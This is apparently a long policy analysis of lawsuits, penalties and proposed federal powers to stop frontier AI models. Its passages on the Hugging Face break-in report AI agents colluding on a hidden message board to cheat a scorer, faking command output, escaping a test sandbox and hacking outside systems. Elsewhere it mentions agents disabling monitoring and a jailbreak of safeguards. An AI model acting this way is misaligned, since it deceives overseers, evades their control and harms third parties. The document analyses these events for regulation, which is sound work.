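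Unlike Bonta, the nonprofits must show that they lost money or property because of the practice they object to, as the Unfair Competition Law has required of private plaintiffs since 2004. They may be able to, because the state's Supreme Court accepted in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending staff time on countering a threat to its mission. They would then have to prove that building advanced models is already an unfair business practice. A chief executive's statement that AI might kill everyone is evidence that the company knew of a danger, but not of how likely the danger is or whether the company's next model would add to it. If the judge thinks that developing and publishing a model involves speech, the companies will also argue that an order to stop is a prior restraint.

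### How much do the penalties hurt?

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. That is about $190,000 a minute. The table shows how long the two companies together would take to earn the maximum penalty under several laws. Florida's figure comes from PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*.

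| Penalty | Maximum | Time to earn it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York or Illinois, operating without a disclosure statement | $1,000 a day | A third of a second, each day |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation for each defendant | Under one second |
| Florida's consumer-protection law | $10,000 per violation | About 3 seconds |
| S.B. 53 | $1 million per violation | About 5 minutes |
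| New York or Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | About 16 minutes |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover, or $3 billion here | 11 days |

A company with half that revenue would take twice as long to earn each of the fixed penalties, but would still take 11 days to earn the European fine, because that fine grows with revenue. The EU uses the previous financial year's revenue, so a fast-growing company would pay somewhat less than its current revenue suggests. S.B. 53's fixed maximum is largest relative to revenue for the smallest companies that can owe it, which would earn that amount in about 17 and a half hours.

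The gain from breaking a rule matters as much as the company's size. Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year and expects a new model to raise its revenue by 1%. Each day it delays release to finish a safeguard costs it about $1.4 million in sales, so it would come out ahead by skipping a one-day safeguard and paying the S.B. 53 maximum, even if it were certain to get caught. Daily penalties could in theory correct this because they grow for as long as the breach lasts, but $1,000 a day is too little. The daily penalty for this company would have to be $50 million to match a fine of 3% of turnover within 30 days.

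Small penalties can add up to a large total, depending on what a court counts as one violation. If the California court counted 80 losses of control against each of the two named OpenAI defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. If it counted a violation for each person who received a misleading statement, a million recipients would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion for each defendant. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties over the marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each deceptive communication. S.B. 53's penalty clause doesn't specify whether a continuing breach is one violation or many.

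Companies also respond to pressures other than fines. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that after the Hugging Face attack, and before any state had sued over it, OpenAI tightened its security at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". Customers, investors and the prospect of a public listing probably mattered more to OpenAI than S.B. 53 did, though that pressure came only after a very public failure.

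### Detection, money and time

Most of what California knows about OpenAI's 80 incidents came from OpenAI, and the state can't punish incidents it doesn't know about. The state complains that the company answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, as quoted in CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). OpenAI says it has cooperated and will continue to. Even with full cooperation, the state could miss incidents, since some agents working inside OpenAI could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as the company itself reported in October.

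Investigators also need people who can interpret the technical evidence. In November 2025 Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Enforcement takes political will too. Bonta sued OpenAI even though the industry attracted $366 billion in venture capital in California in 2026 and helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

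The defendant must also be able to pay. OpenAI and Anthropic could afford any fixed penalty in the table. The states' threshold for catastrophic risk is $1 billion in damage, about a week's revenue for a company earning $50 billion a year, but neither company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. A start-up might go bankrupt over far less, and a Chinese developer with no American assets could ignore a judgment from a court in San Francisco.

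Courts have been slow so far. OpenAI moved Florida's June suit to federal court, and the state called the move an attempt to delay, according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026). A federal judge sent the suit back to state court, Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported on September 10. The two sides had spent more than three months disputing which court should hear the case.

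Attorneys general can act faster by sending letters than by suing. On August 4, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, several of them wrote to the company that it had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). They told it to stop the tests that led to the breach until it could show they were safe (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California filed its suit 118 days after the same disclosure. In January, Bonta moved even faster against xAI, sending a cease and desist letter over sexual deepfakes made with its Grok model in the same week that he announced an investigation. A company that ignores such a letter breaks no court order, so the attorney general must still sue to make it comply.

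## When should officials be able to stop a model?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department took two Anthropic models offline within hours and published no evidence to justify it. The states suing OpenAI must prove their claims in court, and by early December none had won an order changing a model. Several proposals in Congress would take a middle course by letting officials stop a model quickly, but only under written rules. The main disputes are over how much danger should justify stopping a model and whom to trust with that power.

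### What an intervention power consists of

A law that lets officials stop a model has to settle ten things:

- the trigger, meaning the kind of danger that justifies an order
- how strong the evidence must be
- who decides
- whether the company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first
- how much of the model's development or use an order can cover
- how long an order lasts
- what the company must do to get it lifted
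- who can review it, and when
- the penalty for disobeying it
- whether other agencies can still act under other laws.

These choices affect one another. Acting on weak evidence does less harm if the order expires in a week or a judge examines it the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June export order settled very few of these choices. It gave no reason, end date or conditions for lifting it.

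### Which developers the FRONTIER Act covers

The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, deals with all ten. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23 with two more sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It grew out of their longer draft, the Great American AI Act. LawAI, a legal think tank, says Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat willing to override state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities had persuaded her to support a bill.

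The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below. The bill measures revenue and spending over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report at each release; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
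| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration, regular summaries of risk from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Assessment at least every six months by a government-licensed evaluator (an IVO) |

A company must meet both financial tests to move up a tier, so a laboratory that had spent $8 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. The emergency power applies to all three tiers.

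The compute threshold leaves a more serious gap. Officials can raise it by regulation but can't lower it, and Anthropic says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The emergency power would not cover those models, even if they proved dangerous.

### How an emergency order would work

Section 8 lets the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

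- giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that isn't publicly available
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The bill sets no minimum probability. It defines an "imminent" catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". A risk can be present even if the disaster is years away, so "imminent" may restrict officials less than it seems to.

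Suppose the secretary decides on March 1 that a model made by Larch, the invented developer from earlier sections, is this dangerous. Larch should normally get notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem. But if the secretary explains in writing that the danger is too urgent for that, a provisional order can bind Larch as soon as Larch receives it. The secretary needs only a preliminary determination and doesn't have to test the model first. The secretary must send Congress a copy of the order within three days.

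Larch has until March 11 to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. The order expires after 45 days, on April 15, or seven days after the hearing decision, whichever comes first. Asking immediately would therefore help Larch. If it asked on March 2, the secretary would have to decide by April 1, and the model could return by April 8 unless the secretary issued a final order.

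The secretary must issue a final order while the provisional order is in force, and must support it with a written finding that gives facts and reasons. If the department has published test methods relevant to the danger, it must apply them to the model before making the finding, but the bill doesn't require it to publish any. The final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time, and must lift it once Larch meets the order's conditions or the danger has passed. If Larch asks the secretary to lift the order, the secretary has 14 days to answer.

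An order can switch a model off entirely or cover only particular users or uses, and it can apply only while a specified safeguard is missing. Unless the secretary decides otherwise, it also covers fine-tuned versions and any later model trained largely on the restricted model's output, so Larch couldn't escape it by copying the model under a new name.

Breaking an order can cost $10 million per violation per day. That is about 7% of daily revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion a year, so a single daily fine might not make it comply. The threat of prison probably would, since anyone who wilfully breaks an order faces up to ten years.

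### Review by the secretary, then by a judge

At the hearing the secretary has to give Larch the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define "adequate". The secretary also chooses the hearing officer, so Larch would be appealing to the department that had just shut down its model.

Larch can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The court must set a timetable within ten days, but the order normally stays in force while the case proceeds. The judge can overturn the order only if it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. This test is much easier for the government to meet than having to persuade the judge that the model is dangerous.

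Courts ordinarily can't review a provisional order unless a final one follows. The June restrictions lasted 18 days, so a similar shutdown could begin and end without a judge examining the evidence. The bill makes an exception for claims that section 8 or the secretary's authority is unconstitutional. That may not help a company that accuses officials of punishing it for criticism, because the company would be challenging one order rather than the law. By contrast, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would make emergency powers "subject to prompt judicial review" and reserve them for threats that existing safety standards don't cover.

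The public might not learn why a model was taken offline. The secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones. In discussing the bill's predecessor, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised the issue of free speech because the administration had just forced Anthropic's models offline without a public explanation. Section 8 would still allow the government to keep a model offline for up to 45 days without explaining why to the public, although it would have to tell Congress.

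### What would happen to state laws

Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names California's S.B. 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315 as the kind of law the section targets. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and enforce general laws, such as the consumer-protection laws behind the suits against OpenAI.

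Section 9 would probably invalidate California's proposals for state-licensed auditors and a 48-hour reporting deadline. The state's proposed emergency orders might still be valid, because the section doesn't mention shutdown powers.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Congress moves at tech pace*, identifies a drafting problem that is easy to fix. The ban on state laws does not depend on the federal duties that would replace them. If a court struck down the federal disclosure rules on free-speech grounds, the ban could remain, and developers would have neither set of rules to follow.

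### Anthropic's draft and the other proposals

In June, Anthropic called for a federal power to block dangerous releases as part of its Advanced AI Framework. The framework would apply to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly research spending on AI exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Such a developer would be covered even with no sales if it spent enough on research. Anthropic opposed overriding state law unless Congress passed something "at least as strong as the framework we are proposing today", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

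On October 16 Politico reported that Anthropic was showing lawmakers a draft bill, the AEGIS Act. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* says the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model. Evaluators registered with the department would have 72 hours to notify it of any imminent danger, and developers could pay these evaluators.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require some AI companies to keep the technical ability to cut off users or shut a system down. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them.

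| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's AEGIS draft | AI Kill Switch Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What justifies an order | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same numbers, but only from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control | An incident that has already happened, such as a loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills 10 people or does $100 million in damage |
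| Who can stop the model | The commerce secretary | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | The homeland security secretary, after consulting commerce and intelligence officials |
| When a judge is involved | After a final order | Before any suspension | After the order, if the company petitions within 60 days |
| Other federal agencies | Can't restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk | Can't suspend a model | Keep their existing powers |
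| State laws | Overrides them on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Overrides some in the same areas | Does not override them |

A kill-switch order has no expiry date. The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the request fails if the department doesn't answer within five days. Disobeying an order can cost the company $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's figure.

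Trahan has since been rewriting the FRONTIER Act. On November 19 she released a summary of a revision that would turn the act's ban on state laws into "floor preemption", under which states could keep any law more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The revision would also let officials order corrections short of a shutdown. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that it would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors, and that Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes.

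Developers want a federal law to set one set of rules, and a federal floor would give them less of that uniformity. The trade group CCIA estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mainly because faster growth would raise tax revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions and covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is of little use for judging the cost of three similar frontier safety laws.

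Two other efforts are less advanced. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, fellow Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar had drafted a bill on catastrophic risk but hadn't introduced it by mid-September. In the House, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of a SAFE AI Act in November.

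### Test case: a disputed jailbreak

Suppose the events of June happened again under these proposals. Researchers show that requests for ordinary repair work can bypass a public model's safeguards, but the model finds only minor, known flaws that weaker models can also find.

Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would first need to know how much computing went into the model. If it took fewer than 10^26 operations, section 8 would give the secretary no power over it. The developer would also have no protection under the clause that stops other federal officials from acting on the same ground, because that clause covers only models above the threshold.

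If the act did cover the model, this demonstration alone probably wouldn't show a catastrophic risk, since minor flaws would cause far less than $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have a better case if it argued that the same trick could unlock far more dangerous hacking abilities. Section 8 would let the department impose a provisional order while it tested that theory. A final order would be hard to defend in court if the tests found no such abilities.

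The developer's best reply is that rival models can do the same thing, but that might help less than it seems. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can get elsewhere, unless the other source is also an AI model. The developer could still argue that help from a rival's chatbot is "publicly available", a phrase the bill uses separately and doesn't define.

Even if the secretary could act, the process would be better than it was in June, because the developer would receive the reason for the order and the conditions for lifting it. The choice of conditions matters because a developer can block a reported technique but can't prevent every jailbreak. At the time, thezvi argued that nobody could fix the flaw without taking away the model's ability to write secure code. Anthropic instead built a filter against the reported technique.

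Under Anthropic's draft, a judge who saw only the public evidence would probably refuse to suspend the model. The draft's ban on action by other agencies wouldn't have prevented the June order, because that order came from the Commerce Department. A more important limit, as Baker Botts reads the draft, is that the department could act only through the court.

The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause applies only when officials act wholly or largely because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so officials could face fewer limits by alleging a smaller danger. Lutnick's letter relied partly on a rule about foreign military intelligence, and officials could argue that such a restriction needs no order under section 8.

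The Kill Switch Act probably wouldn't permit an order, because a jailbreak by a human user isn't one of its listed incidents unless the model goes on to do serious harm or escapes control.

### Test case: agents that break out of a test

The July attack on Hugging Face fits the FRONTIER Act better. Section 8 covers development and internal use, so the model does not have to be on sale. OpenAI's agents both escaped control and carried out a cyberattack without human direction.

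The amount of harm is less certain. Baker Botts noted in November that none of the incidents disclosed by leading developers had caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. But the secretary only needs to show a foreseeable and material risk of such harm, and agents that can break into a major software platform might do far more damage inside a power company. A provisional order would be easy to justify while the agents were active. Once OpenAI shut them down, it could argue that the danger had passed and that the secretary had to lift the order.

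Officials would have more success with a narrow order than with a general suspension. An order that stopped OpenAI from testing hacking agents until it had isolated the test environment would also interrupt far less of the company's work.

Anthropic's draft also covers cyberattacks and escapes from control, and the same uncertainty about the amount of harm applies. Needing a judge's approval is a bigger drawback here than in the jailbreak case, because agents already inside other companies' systems can do more damage while the government prepares its court papers.

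The Kill Switch Act leaves the most doubt about whether it would cover the OpenAI hack, even though Rep. Lieu said the hack showed the need for mandatory safeguards (Rep. Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Under the bill, a loss of control can justify an order no matter how little damage it does. But the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were in a test when they escaped. The text was drafted on July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the drafters may not have had such a case in mind. Lieu could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. OpenAI could still argue that the test counted as "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

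### Are the thresholds too high?

Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that Anthropic's draft wouldn't let the government stop a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. It also notes that the draft leaves out other harms, such as fraud. The objection to the threshold is correct, but it applies equally to the FRONTIER Act, which uses the same numbers. The Act covers more kinds of danger than the draft, though, including chemical and nuclear weapons and large thefts by unsupervised agents.

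Nobody can forecast whether a jailbreak will lead to $900 million in damage or $1.1 billion, so the threshold mainly separates disasters from smaller harms. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of helping to kill 20 people and another has a 1% chance of contributing to 100,000 deaths. The expected number of deaths is 12 for the first model and 1,000 for the second. Officials might be able to stop the second, if a 1% risk is enough to be "material". They couldn't stop the first, though almost anyone would want them to be able to order a fix.

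The word "imminent" causes a different problem with biological weapons. Months could pass between a model's advice and an attack. If officials had to wait until the attack was close, the attacker would already have the advice, and switching off the model would achieve little. The FRONTIER Act's definition partly avoids this because it covers a "present" risk. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge who gave "imminent" its everyday meaning might conclude that the government had acted too early.

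*Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in two main ways. The draft gives officials almost no power to write detailed rules, and it makes an emergency shutdown harder. Bullock also thought support for regulation had grown since July, so a new bill should go further than the FRONTIER Act.

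Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that the draft translated the June framework into legislative language and left out some of what the company wants. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Cimino described the aim as letting a court block "a model that has dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards", based on an independent evaluator's assessment. That standard is easier to meet than the leaked draft's, since a model can be dangerous and poorly safeguarded before any disaster is imminent. If Anthropic means this, it should remove "imminent" from the bill. Cimino also promised to change the section on state laws to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down.

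Anthropic has an interest in the answer because the law would regulate it. Mother Jones reports that the company spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* cites a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic had put the Senate deal on hold. thezvi concluded that the company feared enforcement against itself more than it worried about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone.

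### Could a president misuse the power?

Bullock also gave the best defence of Anthropic's caution, which is that the powers its draft weakens are the ones a president who disliked a particular company could most easily abuse. In August, a federal judge in California found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

The FRONTIER Act gives the emergency power to a cabinet secretary, who must consult a new under secretary for AI security but appoints that person and doesn't need their agreement. A provisional order issued on the day of a product launch could drive customers to a competitor, and the company might never get to challenge it in court. But the bill forbids a second provisional order on the same facts, so the secretary couldn't keep a model offline indefinitely by issuing one after another.

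However, the bill would also give developers more protection than current law does. In June, Anthropic had no right to a hearing, a deadline or a statement of reasons. A developer that opposes the FRONTIER Act because it distrusts the administration needs to explain why it would be better off under export-control letters.

Requiring a judge's approval in advance is a stronger safeguard, and federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within a day, sometimes before the other side has replied. But a judge with no technical training might hesitate to cut off millions of users based on a short government filing. Congress could combine the two approaches by letting the secretary immediately issue an order that would expire after, say, seven days unless a judge extended it. Officials could then act against escaped agents without waiting for a judge, but would have to show their evidence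 within a week.

### What each mistake costs

Stopping a safe model immediately harms its users and developer, much as Anthropic and its customers were harmed in June. Failing to stop a dangerous one may do no harm or enormous harm, some of it possibly permanent. Officials can reverse a mistaken shutdown the next day, but they can't recall published weights or agents that have copied themselves to other people's computers, because an emergency order binds only the developer and those working with it.

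Suppose taking a popular model offline for a week would cost its developer and customers $1 billion. Preventing $1 billion of harm would justify the shutdown only if the harm were otherwise certain. But if the feared harm is a pandemic that would kill a million people, and each life is valued at $13 million, roughly the figure US transport officials use, the shutdown is worthwhile at any probability above 1 in 13,000.

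On these figures, $1 billion is not an especially high threshold for switching off a popular model, but it is far too high for a restriction that costs little. Spending $1 million to block one dangerous use would be worthwhile if it avoided a one-in-five chance of $10 million in damage. Neither the FRONTIER Act's emergency power nor Anthropic's draft would let officials order this, because both use one threshold for every kind of order. A law could instead let officials require a small fix on modest evidence of modest harm, and keep the $1 billion test for a full suspension.

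The costs of stopping a model also influence the evaluators who are supposed to report dangers. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. An IVO that misses such a risk could lose its licence, but injured people can't sue it unless it committed wilful misconduct. It may also lose a paying client if it raises a false alarm. Evaluators would probably be more willing to report a danger if they expected a limited correction rather than a shutdown of the client's main product.

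### The next Congress

None of these proposals is law, and bills that haven't passed expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and that overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. If every Democrat voted for a bill, passing it would take four Republican senators, and overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans.

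Trump might well veto a kill-switch bill. In September he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Wiblin sees some signs that kill switches might attract enough votes to override a veto.

If Congress passed an emergency power in 2027, Trump's appointees would be the first to use it. Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick would make the decision if he were still commerce secretary. Democrats who thought in October that Anthropic's draft was too weak may like its requirement for a judge more once they have to decide how much power to give Lutnick.

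## Should government powers begin before any release?

Some serious harms can happen before a company releases a model. No US law written for frontier AI currently lets officials stop a model that only its developer uses, but the FRONTIER Act would let them do so.

Thieves can copy a model's weights as soon as training produces them, and the stolen model would lack the filters that a developer runs on its own servers. Anthropic told investors in October that it had delayed training a new model for more than a month to better protect its weights, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

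A model can also help its developer build the next model faster. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought estimates that fewer than 100 people are behind the biggest advances in AI. A company whose model could do their work could run thousands or millions of copies of it, and each generation might build the next one faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR concluded in November that progress at Anthropic was already very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from its own models. Outsiders can't check the estimate because of Anthropic's redactions. A rule that applies from release does nothing about this danger, because the company gets the speed-up without releasing the model.

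Finally, a model can escape control while its developer is testing it, as happened at OpenAI in July.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how well its agents could hack. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to be sealed off. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened, mostly between July 7 and July 13. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for six days in total.

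On July 8, after deciding it couldn't solve its task honestly, an agent set up a message board that other agents could reach. More than 50 agents posted on it within a few hours, according to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), and about 1,200 eventually used it to help one another cheat. They quickly found a way to cheat on any of the exercises, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would fail them if it detected the cheating, so they spent days trying to fool it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and about 700 agents joined it.

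OpenAI first reported that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the exercises, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators read the agents' written reasoning and found that the most common motive was to learn how the scorer worked. A company that believed the first explanation might restrict access to the solutions without addressing the main motive.

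OpenAI later acknowledged that its system had also accessed four other public services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). According to Greenblatt, OpenAI also said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of its own infrastructure continued after July 13.

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, but its agreement with them excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and the full extent of the breach from the investigation. Their account is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved, but it can't settle whether OpenAI took reasonable care, a central issue in California's suit.

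In September, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026).

### Which duties applied in July?

California's S.B. 53 already required OpenAI to publish a safety framework and send summaries of its internal-use risk assessments to the state, but neither duty required it to stop the test.

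According to California, the break-in also fell below the law's threshold for an incident report. The law counts a loss of control only if someone is hurt. The agents' behavior came fairly close to the law's definition of deception, because they faked the output of their own commands in more than 7% of the transcripts. But the investigators found that this rarely seemed intended to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. The law's compute threshold may also exclude the model behind most of the attack.

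How the EU's rules apply depends on which model was responsible. An internal model carried out most of the attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, during the attack, so it would struggle to argue that this model was still a research project. For the internal model, OpenAI could rely on the AI Act's research exemption, unless courts accept the Commission's view that the rules apply once a model escapes and affects the European market. Either way, the Commission couldn't enforce the duty to report serious incidents until August 2.

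Lawmakers could close most of this gap with a narrow rule requiring developers to report any case in which their model enters someone else's computers without permission, even if no one is hurt and the model is not on sale.

### Proposals that start with training

The mildest proposals would only give officials more information. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants companies to report to the government how much of their AI research they have automated, according to thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism*. In a July letter, 1,224 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, as thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, support preparing this option now rather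 than slowing AI now, because a slowdown could delay new medicines and other benefits. They want to start with policies that would do little harm if the danger proves exaggerated.

Amodei wants officials to have much broader powers, and he now wants those powers to begin earlier. In June he argued that the government should block or reverse the release of models that failed safety tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed federal rules that would begin with training. Companies would assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government testers or licensed outsiders would examine the models, and evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as its employees. Officials could block training, internal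 use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. They would have to follow a defined procedure, which Anthropic did not get when the federal government forced its models offline in June.

The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). A company would have to prove that its safeguards worked before crossing each new limit.

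### How a waiting period would work

Amodei also proposed making companies wait before using a much stronger model to help improve the next one. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could make it much longer.

Suppose Larch, the invented developer from earlier sections, needs 120 days to build its next model with help from its old one. It then finishes a new model that doubles the speed of its research, which would cut the job to 60 days. If Larch must wait 60 days before using the new model, it does half the work during the wait with the old model. It does the other half in 30 days with the new one. The job takes 90 days, so the wait has cost Larch 30 days. In general, as long as the wait is shorter than the job would take with the old model,

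delay per generation = length of the wait × (1 − 1/speed-up).

If the new model made research ten times faster, the same wait would set Larch back 54 days. The rule therefore slows a company only a little when AI contributes little to its research, but a lot once AI does most of it. That makes the rule a reasonable speed limit, if officials can tell which models have to wait.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and says it used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

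The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled these measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives its median estimates. The six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this figure. The waiting periods would do more:

| Length of wait | Delay before AI can fully automate AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
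| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are very uncertain. For the longer wait, Lifland also generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait.

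Several critics doubt that the plan would achieve much. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI called the proposed waiting periods "too fast", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Charlie Bullock of LawAI liked the essay, but pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic had backed, its October draft, included none of these measures. Anthropic's own pause is also hard to verify because, as Tech Trenches notes, nobody outside the company saw the original training date.

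### Sacks's objections

David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect large companies from smaller competitors. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs but businesses making small custom models can't. This would be a serious problem if the rules covered everyone, but Amodei's proposals are aimed at frontier companies, and Congress could exempt smaller ones with revenue and spending thresholds like those in the FRONTIER Act. The waiting period would probably burden the leading companies most, because they are the ones that build much stronger models.

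In September, Sacks had made a different argument that is harder to dismiss. He said that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, so they can slow down without anyone's permission, and that the threat of product-liability suits already gives them a reason to be careful, according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026).

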